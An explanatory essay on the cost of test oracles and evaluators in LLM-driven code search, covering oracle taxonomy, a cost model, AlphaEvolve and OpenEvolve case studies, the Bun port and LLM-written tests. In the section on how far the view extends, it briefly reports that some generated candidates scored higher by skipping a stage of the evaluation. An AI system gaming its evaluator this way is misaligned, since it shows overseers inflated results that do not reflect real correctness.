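# The cost of the evaluator in automated code generation: why a correct test oracle is not free

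## What a test oracle is and what it costs

Automated code generation uses software to write other software. Most current systems use large language models, which turn a description in ordinary language into code, and asking one for a thousand versions of a function takes little more effort than asking for one. Each version, whether a whole program or a single change to one, is a candidate. A search generates candidates, scores them, and keeps or refines the best. The scoring needs an evaluator, which is the whole procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, including the inputs it uses and the machinery that runs the code. Every evaluator contains a test oracle, which is whatever determines the correct behaviour for a given input or situation. Some oracles need no new work because somebody built them years ago for another purpose, while others take months of work or depend on a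 choice that nobody has made yet.

### A refund service and four evaluators

All the numbers in the following example are invented. An online shop runs a refund program that takes a customer's request, checks that the order qualifies, calculates the amount, tells the bank to pay and records the payment. The shop wants a better version and uses a code generator to produce a thousand candidates.

The simplest way to separate correct candidate programs from incorrect ones is a test. For example, a customer buys two $40 shirts at a 10% discount, pays $72, and returns one. The refund should be $36. A test sets up that order, runs the candidate to calculate the refund, and compares the result with 36. A candidate that omits the discount returns $40 and fails. A computer can run a small collection of such tests, called a test suite, in seconds.

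Some faults appear only when requests overlap. Suppose the customer's connection drops, her phone sends the request again, and two copies of the service pick up the two requests at once. Each looks up the order, finds no refund on record, and pays. To rule this out, an engineer can write a state model, which is a formal description of the states a system can be in and the steps between them. The engineer then states an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. Here the invariant is that the shop never pays twice for the same returned item. A program called a model checker searches the reachable states for one that breaks it. A looser invariant, that refunds never exceed what the customer paid, would miss this fault because two payments of $36 come to exactly $72. If the checker finds no violation, that result covers only the model, and the code still has to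 match it.

Suppose two candidates both pay the right amount exactly once, but one pays as soon as the courier scans the parcel and the other pays after the warehouse has opened it. The shop wants the version that brings more customers back, and it can't tell which that is by reading the code. It might find out with a production experiment, in which it randomly assigns real customers to one version or the other and compares how many have ordered again after ninety days. If it can't wait that long, it may compare satisfaction ratings from the following morning. Those ratings are a proxy, a measure that is easier to obtain than the outcome that matters and is used in its place.

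Someone must also decide who gets a refund, including whether the thirty-day limit runs from the order or the delivery and whether sale items qualify. Until someone with the authority to decide does so, a test for a request made 31 days after the order has no expected result. This is a policy decision, a choice among defensible aims or rules. It is an unusual evaluator because it runs no code and instead sets what the test, the model and the experiment should accept. People disagree about whether technical facts (facts about code, machines, inputs and their effects) could ever settle the choice on their own.

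### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), the standard survey of the subject by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. In a 1981 text quoted by the software tester Michael Bolton on his site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". He said it could be a table, a set of values worked out by hand, simulation results, or an informal description of the requirements.

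Howden thought that testing required a test oracle. In a 1982 paper, Elaine Weyuker looked at programs that lack one, which she called non-testable. Her examples included programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". People write a new physics simulation, for instance, because they don't already know its output. But she observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. A cosine of 4.2 is wrong whatever the angle, and a tester can reject a $90 refund on a $72 order without calculating the discounts.

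Barr and colleagues formally describe testing as consisting of stimuli and observations. A stimulus is anything that can change what the program does, including its obvious inputs, the contents of a database or the time on the clock. An observation can be an output, a running time or the power the machine draws. A test oracle *D* is a partial function from sequences of stimuli and observations to true or false, where "partial" means that *D* is undefined for some sequences. They also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1, partly because an exact oracle tends to take a lot of computation.

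The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. Barr and colleagues considered it a bottleneck for test automation. Researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but better inputs don't show whether the program responded to them correctly. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles based on a formal specification, and only 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle is available, which they thought was the normal situation for most testing in industry.

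In the same DevelopSense post, Bolton objects to the word "correctness", because an output is correct only relative to some model or principle. A calculator that displays the answer to 2 + 2 in white on a white background has produced the correct output but is useless. A desktop clock that drifts by a few tenths of a second and resets itself every minute is almost never exactly right, but its users don't mind. Oracles can also be out of date or contradict one another. Bolton and his colleague James Bach prefer to think of an oracle as a way to recognise a problem.

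For human testers this may be mostly a change of emphasis. It matters more for an automated search because, as Bolton also points out, a machine can make an observation only if somebody has anticipated it and encoded it. A refund candidate that pays $36 and also writes the customer's card number into a public log will pass the $36 test, though a person watching the log would object at once.

### Where an oracle comes from

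Barr and colleagues sort oracles by the source of their information, as specified, derived, implicit or human.

A specification states what a program should do, in ordinary or formal language, and a formal one can serve directly as a specified oracle. Specified oracles also include state models and conditions that programmers write next to the code. Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim (2025), in *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs*, illustrate such conditions with a stack, a collection in which the last item added is the first removed. An assertion in a single test might require that the stack is not empty after two items are added. A contract on the "push" operation is more general, requiring that after any push, in any execution, the top item is the one just added.

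One problem with specified oracles is that formal specifications are rare. Those that exist are abstractions, so they may leave out behaviour that matters or allow behaviour that can't happen. Someone also has to translate between the specification's terms and the program's. For example, a state model of the refund service has a state "paid", while the real service has a database entry, a reply from the bank, and sometimes a timeout with no reply. The engineer must decide which of these counts as "paid" before using the model to check the service.

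Without a specification, testers derive an oracle from something else they have. A regression test records the previous version's answers and requires the new version to give the same ones. A differential test runs independently developed programs on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Davis and Weyuker called the other program a pseudo-oracle, and with several programs a majority vote can pick the answer. Both methods take little work if the other program already exists, but both can carry over its mistakes. If the shop's current service ignores discounts, a regression suite built from it requires a $40 refund for the returned shirt and rejects every candidate that refunds $36. It can also be hard to see what an oracle was derived from. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that a description which a model generates from faulty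 code still derives from that code, even if the next test generator reads only the description.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, avoids the need for a known answer by comparing several runs of one program. For example, few people know *e*<sup>0.3</sup> to ten decimal places, but *e*<sup>0.3</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.3</sup> must equal 1, so a tester can check a program that computes *e*<sup>x</sup> by running it on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiplying the results. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and it needn't involve arithmetic. Barr and colleagues describe a study of web search engines that used relations such as the rule that a query whose results combine those of two others must return at least as many pages as either. For programs with random behaviour, testers can check a relation statistically.

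Satisfying a relation of this sort is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A program that computes 2<sup>x</sup> by mistake passes the check above, and so does a program that returns 1 for every input. In the refund example, returning two shirts in separate parcels should bring the same total refund as returning them together, to within a cent of rounding. A candidate that always refunds zero also satisfies this relation. The relation also assumes that the shop charges no fee per parcel, which is another decision someone has to make. People mostly find metamorphic relations by reading the program and thinking about it, and Barr and colleagues call automating that step the biggest challenge for the method.

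Implicit oracles require no knowledge of the program's purpose, because crashes, memory leaks and deadlocks (processes stuck waiting for each other) are faults in nearly any software. Some systems are exceptions because they are built to provoke crashes. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and watches for something to break, works because the same oracle applies to every input. The main limitation of implicit oracles is that they miss wrong results that don't cause such a fault, such as a payment of $40 instead of $36.

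When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues divide the human effort into writing oracles and evaluating outcomes. Much of the research they review tries to reduce one or the other, for example by shortening tests or making machine-generated inputs readable. In one set of case studies, Afshan and colleagues found that people judged tests faster and more accurately when the text in them resembled real language. Pastore and colleagues found it feasible to pay strangers online to do the judging, but the strangers needed enough documentation to know what the program was for, and someone has to write it.

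### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can pass a wrong candidate, which is a false acceptance, or fail a correct one, which is a false rejection. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls these a "miss" and a "false alarm". The literature uses "false positive" for both errors. Molina and colleagues, like many researchers in testing, use it for a false rejection, while many papers on code generation use it for a false acceptance.

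Barr and colleagues write *G* for the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), meaning that everything it accepts is right, and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts everything that is right. False acceptances violate soundness, and false rejections violate completeness. In general, no practical oracle has both properties. Because *G* is unavailable except in trivial cases, nobody can look up how often a given oracle errs.

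A single test can both accept wrong code and reject correct code. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only whether the result is sorted will accept a function that scrambles the original, even if the test runs every line of the code. If the test also requires a particular order for tied items, it will reject a correct function, because the requirement doesn't mention ties. Automatic oracle generators have had trouble with this second kind of error. Molina and colleagues report that up to 47% of the assertions from TOGA, a neural system from 2022, were false alarms. That figure predates the current language models and shouldn't be applied to them.

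Molina and colleagues regard false alarms as more serious than missed faults, since false alarms send developers after bugs that aren't there, whereas a tester can strengthen an oracle that misses faults. In a search over many candidates, missed faults are probably worse. Losing one correct candidate matters little if others remain, but a wrong one that passes can reach customers, and every further candidate adds another chance of an error. False alarms are a serious problem for a search, however, if the evaluator systematically rejects correct candidates. The regression suite that expects $40 rejects all of them, so the search can run forever without finding one.

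### Five costs

Someone first has to decide what is correct. This takes a moment for the $36 refund, but it may take several meetings and legal advice for the thirty-day limit. Molina and colleagues describe generating oracles automatically as "akin to guessing the intention of the developer". Guessing fails when there is no intention to guess, and the developer may never have decided what should happen on day 31.

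Writing the decision down is separate work, often for a different person. The shop's owner may know what she wants but not how to express it as an invariant. An engineer who could write the invariant in an afternoon may have to ask her whether sale items qualify.

Running the evaluator takes computer time, or staff time if a person does the judging. It can also mean waiting for results, and spending more money doesn't always shorten the wait. In the illustration, the experiment on repeat orders takes ninety days. If the shop has enough customers to compare ten candidates at once, testing a thousand candidates takes a hundred rounds, or 9,000 days (nearly twenty-five years), and faster computers would not shorten that.

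The fifth cost is keeping the evaluator up to date. Barr and colleagues write that specifications "rapidly fall out of date when they exist at all". The work required depends on the kind of change. After a bug fix the old oracle remains valid, and after a new feature someone must extend it. When the requirements themselves change, the old and new oracles give different verdicts on the same input, so someone must find and replace the old expectations. If the shop cuts its limit from thirty days to fourteen, a test that still expects a refund on day 20 will reject correct candidates. A survey by Liang and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2026, still lists test maintenance as an open problem for language models.

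### A cost model

A simple formula puts these expenses next to the price of generation, with *N* for the number of candidates:

total cost = building the evaluator + *N* × (generating one candidate + evaluating one candidate) + expected loss from false acceptances

The first term includes the cost of deciding and writing, and maintenance adds to it each time the requirements change. The middle term covers the cost of running. The formula includes waiting only if someone puts a price on delay. Otherwise, the model understates the cost of slow evaluators.

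In this example, which again uses invented figures and leaves out the loss term for now, the shop spends $4,000 to build an evaluator for its refund service. It generates 1,000 candidates at $0.02 each and evaluates them at $0.05 each, which adds $70 and brings the total to $4,070. If generation became ten times cheaper, at $0.002 per candidate, the shop would save $18, or 0.4% of the total. Halving the cost of building the evaluator would save $2,000.

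The result depends heavily on *N*. With a million candidates at the same unit prices, the total is $74,000, and the same tenfold drop in the price of generation saves $18,000, or 24%. Evaluation then makes up $50,000 of the remaining $56,000. Reuse has a similar effect, because a team that runs a hundred searches against one evaluator pays the $4,000 only once. Cheaper generation therefore matters a good deal when the evaluator already exists or serves many searches, but very little when each problem needs a new one.

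The loss term can outweigh the rest. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the evaluator passes a candidate that overpays each refund by $4, and that the shop would make 50,000 refunds before anyone noticed. The shop would lose $200,000, so the expected loss is $4,000, as much as the evaluator cost to build. A better evaluator would reduce the expected loss but increase the first term.

People disagree about how much work it takes in practice to build an evaluator, and about who or what can do that work. Some think many problems already come with a good evaluator, such as an existing test suite or a trusted older program, so for much useful work there is almost nothing to build. Others think that where the evaluator is missing, models can build it with more compute, writing tests and specifications as easily as they write candidate programs. Still others think people have to decide part of what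 counts as correct, and that no stock of old tests or amount of compute can replace that decision.

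## The view that many problems already have a good evaluator

Much programming work improves or replaces software already in use, which often comes with tests and usage records. People who hold this view think an automated search can use these as its evaluator, which would bring the first term of the cost model close to zero.

### Performance problems in computer systems

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that performance problems in research on computer systems, such as networks, databases and cloud schedulers, "naturally admit reliable verifiers". In over a third of the papers they surveyed at the field's top venues, the main contribution was an algorithm that improves performance.

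A researcher can find out whether a new algorithm is faster or cheaper by running the system on a representative workload and measuring it. Checking that the system still works is usually easy too. For example, a test can check that a load balancer, which spreads tasks across machines, schedules every task, or that a router forwards every packet. The changed code is often short enough for a person to read. Researchers in this field also write simulators, which are programs that imitate the relevant behaviour of a real system, and testing in a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster than testing on the real system.

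Cheng and colleagues ran their searches mainly with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In each round, OpenEvolve builds a prompt from the problem statement and some earlier candidates with their scores. One or more language models write a new candidate, and the evaluator runs it in the simulator on a fixed set of workloads and scores it. OpenEvolve stores the result and selects candidates with some variety for the next prompt, because a search that always builds on the top scorer tends to get stuck. The loop ends when a candidate is good enough, the budget runs out or the researcher stops it.

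One of their case studies concerns spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than normal but can be taken back by the provider at any time. Every interruption delays the job, because it has to set up on another machine. A job with a deadline should therefore use spot instances as much as it can while still finishing on time. Wu and colleagues had published the best known policy, Uniform Progress, in 2024, along with a simulator. The policy compares the job's progress with an even pace and, if the job is behind, uses whatever machine is available.

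Cheng and colleagues reused the simulator. A candidate was valid only if it met every deadline, and its score was the average saving. The search used 30% of the recorded availability patterns to discourage candidates that only suited particular data, and the final figures came from the full set. The best candidate, which appeared in round 389 of 400, saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average and up to 16.7% more on individual patterns. The search took five hours and cost less than $20. The new policy tracks how stable spot instances have been recently, and if there is time to spare, it waits instead of taking a machine it will probably lose again.

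The other case concerns mixture-of-experts models, which are language models divided into many subnetworks, or "experts", with only some used for any given piece of text. Popular experts overload the chips they run on, so a program has to copy them and spread the copies across chips. DeepSeek's open-source program took about 540 milliseconds to do this, while an unpublished one from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. Cheng and colleagues used a 168-line simulator as the evaluator, with a record of changing loads based on two existing datasets. After about five hours and less than $10, the search found a program that took 3.7 milliseconds and achieved the same balance. The paper's text reports a fivefold speedup, which fits those times, but its summary table reports only a twofold one.

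Results on the other nine tasks were mixed. One search only matched the published cost, and another, on compressing a model's weights, produced a model that predicted text 14.2% worse by the usual measure. In the original version of a database scheduling task, the search rediscovered the published algorithm, probably because the language model had seen the paper in training. Different students ran these searches in the summer of 2025 without much tuning, and Cheng and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound. That seems reasonable for the search itself, since current models are much stronger. However, stronger models don't make a simulator more accurate, and a policy that does best in simulation may still need a live trial.

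### What AlphaEvolve asks of its user

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, the user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve calls the function on every candidate and cannot modify it.

For some problems, the evaluator is short. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side 1. The evaluator has to check that the eleven hexagons lie inside the outer one without overlapping, and measure the outer one. Stating this problem exactly is therefore most of the work of writing its evaluator.

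Production code needs more. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends three tiers of tests. The first checks whether the code is safe and permissible to run, and code that fails gets a score such as −10,000 so that the search ignores it. The second checks correctness, and the third measures performance. The guide advises partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five gets 0.8, because the score then reflects how close the program is. That score helps steer the search, but it isn't enough for the shop to put a refund program into service.

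Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. For one inequality whose score was quick to compute, a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars.

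When Georgiev and colleagues worked on the finite-field Kakeya problem, much of the evaluator already existed, because mathematicians had settled what counts as a solution and other people had built Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The problem asks how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a program that constructs such sets. A scoring function can test this program only on particular cases, so Georgiev and colleagues gave it to another Google system, Deep Think, which proved that the construction is correct and derived a formula for the size of the sets. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve sometimes performs poorly when a problem has no score that improves gradually.

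AlphaEvolve also has engineering uses. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit simplification among the applications in the system's original white paper. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a better probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and, in this case, flags requests for help with cyberattacks. They gave it an existing design, and their evaluator scored candidates on a weighted combination of the rates at which they flagged harmless requests and missed attacks. AlphaEvolve found a design that beat the baselines, with a probability above 95% when they resampled the data.

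Computing that score takes little work once somebody has labelled requests as attacks or harmless, and Kramár and colleagues needed those labelled requests for the rest of their project anyway. They also had to decide how many missed attacks were as bad as one false alarm.

### Rewrites with an old program to copy

A rewrite moves a program to another language or design and is meant to preserve its behaviour, so the old program can serve as an oracle for the new one.

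Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript code, in 2021 in a language called Zig. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig and recurring memory bugs. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such bugs before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to move the Zig code to Rust in eleven days that May. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner, who discloses that he works there, used a model the company had not yet released.

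Two oracles already existed when the port began. One was Bun's own test suite, which on Linux runs about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. The suite happened to be written in TypeScript, so it worked on the Rust version without translation. The other was the Zig code, which served as the reference for the translation. Bun's developers had built both during five years of ordinary work on the product.

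The model usage before the merge would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks doing the port by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He accepted the new version after the whole test suite had passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted, and he had run several commands himself.

Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a line of Zig that both carried out a step and checked its result. The Rust construct that looks equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so that version skipped the step. Debug builds, which developers use to find faults, worked normally.

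An improvement also caused one of the suite's tests to fail. It required Bun to report an error instead of crashing when it read data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory for nested data, so it read the data without an error and failed the test. The test had turned the old program's limit into a requirement, much as the shop's regression suite does with the discount error.

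Sumner's account is first-hand and comes from a company with an interest in the result, but outsiders can check parts of it. He says Anthropic now ships the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code, its programming tool. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the number of an unreleased Bun version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim.

The second project, described in Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had no old version to translate. In early 2026, Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler of this kind turns programs written in C into processor instructions. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in usage fees, the agents had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three families of processors.

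C is decades old, and programmers have written many tests for it. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, and the new compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of them. He then had the agents compile open-source programs such as SQLite and Redis. The kernel was harder, because compiling it is one large task and all 16 agents kept running into the same bug. Carlini therefore used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. His harness compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files that the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Other people had built GCC and the test suites for their own purposes, and Carlini could use them for free.

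Carlini still writes that "most of my effort" went into the tests, the feedback and the rest of the environment around the model. He thinks the verifier in such a project has to be nearly perfect, or the model will solve the wrong problem. He had to find good test suites, write scripts to build the open-source programs, watch for the model's mistakes and design new tests for them. The $20,000 doesn't include his time. The finished compiler produces slower code than GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one part of the kernel on ordinary PC processors.

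Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner was generally impressed and thinks that manual rewrites and translation are becoming tasks for AI, while design matters more than before.

### The general argument

Wei offers a reason to expect more results like these. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku, and he proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the more easily people can check solutions to a task, the more easily they can train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy to verify in his sense:

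- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check follows the real quality closely.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei's law is about training models, but the same conditions help a search that uses an already trained model. His main example, AlphaEvolve, is such a search. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly says that verifiability is the feature that best predicts what the new methods can automate.

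As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Wei himself notes that such benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The evidence does support the narrower claim that models tend to master what people can measure easily.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, reaches a similar conclusion from electronics, where feedback gets excellent results from mediocre components. A coding agent is a language model inside a feedback loop that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. In his May 2026 post *What's Easy Now?*, Brooker expects that in the long run tasks with effective feedback will be easy for agents and tasks without it will be hard. A storage engine, the part of a database that reads and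 writes data, has a fairly simple specification, and with the right tools an agent can work towards it without human involvement. A website has to be easy for people to use, and people give slow and inconsistent feedback. Brooker therefore thinks many people have the order of difficulty backwards when they assume the storage engine is harder.

Wei uses nearly the same example to argue the opposite. He says any layperson can quickly verify that a site like Instagram works, even though writing it takes a team years. A layperson can notice a button that does nothing, but she can't check a thousand candidates in an afternoon, and she won't see that two overlapping requests would pay the same refund twice. Brooker seems to be right about websites by Wei's own five conditions. Brooker's argument also makes the specification more important, and he includes languages for state models among the tools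 that would supply the feedback. Somebody has to write the specification for a storage engine before the loop can run without people.

### How far the view extends

Cheng and colleagues expect the method to work under three conditions: the change is isolated from the rest of the system, an evaluator can reliably tell which candidate is better and whether it still does the same job, and each evaluation is fast and uses few resources.

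The refund calculation would probably meet all three conditions, but plenty of software doesn't. A protocol that keeps many machines in agreement fails the first because its parts interact across the whole system. Database queries can fail the second because no general method can decide whether a rewritten query still returns the same results. Work such as training a model across thousands of chips fails the third. A search may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations. If each takes many hours and costs hundreds of dollars, the search will take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

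Even a suitable problem can require the researcher to decide how to score solutions. In the mixture-of-experts case, OpenEvolve needed a single score, and Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how to weigh speed against balance before giving them equal weight. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, describes the system as optimizing whatever the user's harness measures. Cheng and colleagues found that some candidates scored higher by skipping a stage of the evaluation.

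Cheng and colleagues note that their headline times and prices cover only the automated loop. Researchers also typically spent between a few hours and a few days refining the prompt, the evaluator and the experimental setup. That is still far less time than designing the algorithm by hand would take, but several of these projects began with a simulator from a published paper. *CVEvolve* (2026), which presents a rival system for scientific data, likewise notes that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve both assume that the user already has an evaluation function and data to run it on.

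Cheng and colleagues also asked 31 PhD students in the field how they divide their research time. The students reported spending 21.5% of it on designing the algorithm and 20.1% on evaluation, which means implementing a solution and measuring it. Building the simulator or test system, choosing the problem, and writing the paper are separate stages, and Cheng and colleagues say their method makes none of these easier or harder.

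The two automated stages add up to 41.6%. If a search did both instantly and for nothing, 58.4% of the work would remain, and the project would go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.416) ≈ 1.71

A project that takes a student 100 weeks would still take more than 58 weeks. For a tenfold speed-up, the student would also have to cut the remaining work by about 83%. Running several searches at once doesn't change this, because the student has to do that work personally.

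The survey is small and covers one American university, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. It also measures only speed, so it misses any cases where a search finds a better algorithm than the student would have. Other tools may shorten the remaining stages, since coding assistants can already help to build simulators. That would reduce the work of building an evaluator, but it wouldn't show that one already exists.

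### Free, or paid for earlier

Wei acknowledges that checking is often easy because of earlier work, which he calls "front-loading". A competition answer is trivial to check with the answer key, and a coding exercise is easy to check with good test cases, but somebody had to produce the key and the tests. Alperen Keles, whose earlier post Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. An inherited suite therefore also reflects its writers' opinions about what was worth checking.

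GCC was nearly free for Carlini because its contributors had already built it for other purposes, anyone can use it, and one more user adds almost nothing to their costs. The same is true of the spot-instance simulator. The 168-line simulator was specific to its project, but it probably took little work to build because the problem was narrow and the data was available.

Bun's test suite was free only in the sense that it had already been paid for. When Sumner decided whether to port Bun, he could reasonably ignore what the suite had cost, since human engineers would have relied on it too. A company with a program of similar size but few tests can't expect the same port for $165,000. It would first have to write a test suite, or accept a translation it could hardly check.

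An inherited evaluator also works for only some goals. Suppose the shop in the invented example wants its refund program to run faster but doesn't want to change the amounts it pays. It can replay last year's requests through the old program and each candidate and compare the answers, which might take an engineer a day to set up. That comparison doesn't help if the shop wants to fix the discount error. It also doesn't help if the shop wants to start offering refunds as store credit, because last year's records contain no such refunds, so the engineer has to ask what the right answers are.

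## The view that more compute can build the missing evaluator

The shop in the invented example has no old records of refunds paid as store credit, but it may have a page describing the policy. It could give that page to a language model and ask for tests. People who hold this view expect the search to produce the evaluator as well. The shop would then spend a few dollars on model usage instead of $4,000 on building an evaluator, and the evaluator would improve with each new model.

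There are several ways to build an evaluator with more compute. A model can write the tests or judge each candidate directly, or a program can pick out the candidates that agree with one another. The evaluator and the generator can also improve in turn, with each weakness found in the evaluator leading to a repair. Some researchers have models write formal specifications or imitate users. All of these methods need information about what is correct, and computation doesn't always supply it.

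### Models that write tests

The model usually receives a description of the task, the existing code, or both. It generates a test consisting of an input and the program's expected behavior. Other software then compiles and runs the test, and discards it if it breaks. The remaining tests are used to score the candidates.

A generated oracle has to be correct, so that it doesn't reject good programs, and strong, so that it rejects bad ones. For example, the assertion that a refund is never negative is correct but very weak.

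Researchers often measure the strength of a test suite with a mutation score. A tool makes many copies of a program, puts one small fault in each, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. The score is the percentage of copies on which at least one test fails. In the refund illustration, one copy might add the 10% discount to the price of the $40 shirt and refund $44. A test that expects $36 would catch this fault, but a test that only rules out negative refunds would miss it. However, the mutation score is measured against the original program, which may itself be wrong. If that program ignores the discount, a suite that expects a $40 refund can still score very well.

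In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (2025), Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues compared generated assertions with ones that developers wrote. They collected 13,866 assertions from 135 open-source Java projects, all recent enough that the models couldn't have seen them in training. They removed each assertion and asked ten open models to write it again from the rest of the test and the code it calls. The best models matched the developers' wording, at least in part, about 29% of the time. This measure is harsh because two assertions can check the same thing in different words.

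They therefore also measured mutation scores, using one of the best models on four of the projects. The generated assertions averaged 43% and the developers' averaged 45%. With no assertions, the average was 19%, because some faults crash the program and are detected that way.

The 43% rests on very little data. The four projects had only 79 generated assertions. Molinelli and colleagues discarded 32 that didn't compile and 8 that failed when run, then measured the other 39. On three of the four projects, the generated assertions scored lower than the developers', in one case 15% against 25%. The fourth project, where they scored 79% against 61%, raises the average.

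Discarding assertions also depended on having a program that already worked. Generated assertions that failed on the developers' code were discarded, and inspection showed that all eight that failed were wrong. A search for a new program has no working code to run assertions on, so these eight would have stayed in the suite and rejected correct candidates. The developers had also written the inputs, so the model didn't have to.

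Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, gave the models faulty code instead. They took 36 real Java bugs, each with a test that exposes it, and removed the assertions from the tests. They then asked two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o mini, to write new ones without mentioning the bug. A new oracle counted as accurate if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one. The share of accurate oracles was 41% when the models were given only the test, and 54% when they were also given the whole class (the unit of Java code that contains the fault). The best combination of model and prompt reached 74%.

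Many of the failures were oracles that didn't compile, which is probably less of a problem now that coding agents can run the compiler and fix their own mistakes. Wrong expectations are harder to fix this way, because a test that expects the wrong number still compiles. Even with the whole class provided, about 17% of the oracles rejected both the faulty version and the repaired one. Bodicoat and colleagues also used only inputs already known to expose a bug, so their figures don't show how often such oracles would raise false alarms on ordinary, correct code.

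### Agreement between programs and tests

One way to look for wrong expectations without a person is to compare the model's outputs with each other. In the simplest version, the model writes a program and some tests, and the program is kept if it passes them. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, tested this on 64 short Python tasks, with two models making four attempts at each, for a total of 512 attempts. After a basic check of the code's form, 370 programs passed their own tests, and 24 of these (6.5%) failed an independent test suite. The screen also rejected 111 programs that passed the independent suite, nearly a quarter of all the programs that passed it. In 34 of these cases, the only problem was that the tests tried to load the program under a name that didn't exist.

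These tasks were easy, and most attempts were right to begin with. On harder tasks, the share of wrong programs that pass their own tests could well be higher.

CodeT, a method that researchers at Microsoft published in 2022, makes fuller use of agreement. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes many candidate programs for a task.
2. The same model separately writes many tests from the task description.
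3. The system runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the top group.

The idea is that a program can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right. Programs with accidental mistakes therefore fall into small groups, while correct ones form a large group that also passes many of the tests.

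This works only if the mistakes are scattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the description of the refund service mentions the discount only in passing and the model usually overlooks it. Sixty candidates refund $40 and pass ten tests that also expect $40, for a score of 600. Thirty candidates refund $36 and pass fifteen tests, for a score of 450. CodeT chooses from the higher-scoring group, so it returns a program that refunds $4 too much.

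More samples don't solve this, because the programs can share errors. Suppose each program is wrong on 20% of tasks. If the errors were independent, three programs would all be wrong on the same task only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each program's errors come from a misreading that every program shares, all the programs are wrong together on at least 10% of tasks, no matter how many are sampled.

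*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which program versions written separately by people also tended to fail in correlated ways. The paper distinguishes the specification *S* from a coding agent's reading of it, *Ŝ*. If the agent writes both the program and the tests, and *Ŝ* differs from *S*, the program and the tests can agree perfectly with each other while both are wrong about *S*.

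### Search that only looked like learning

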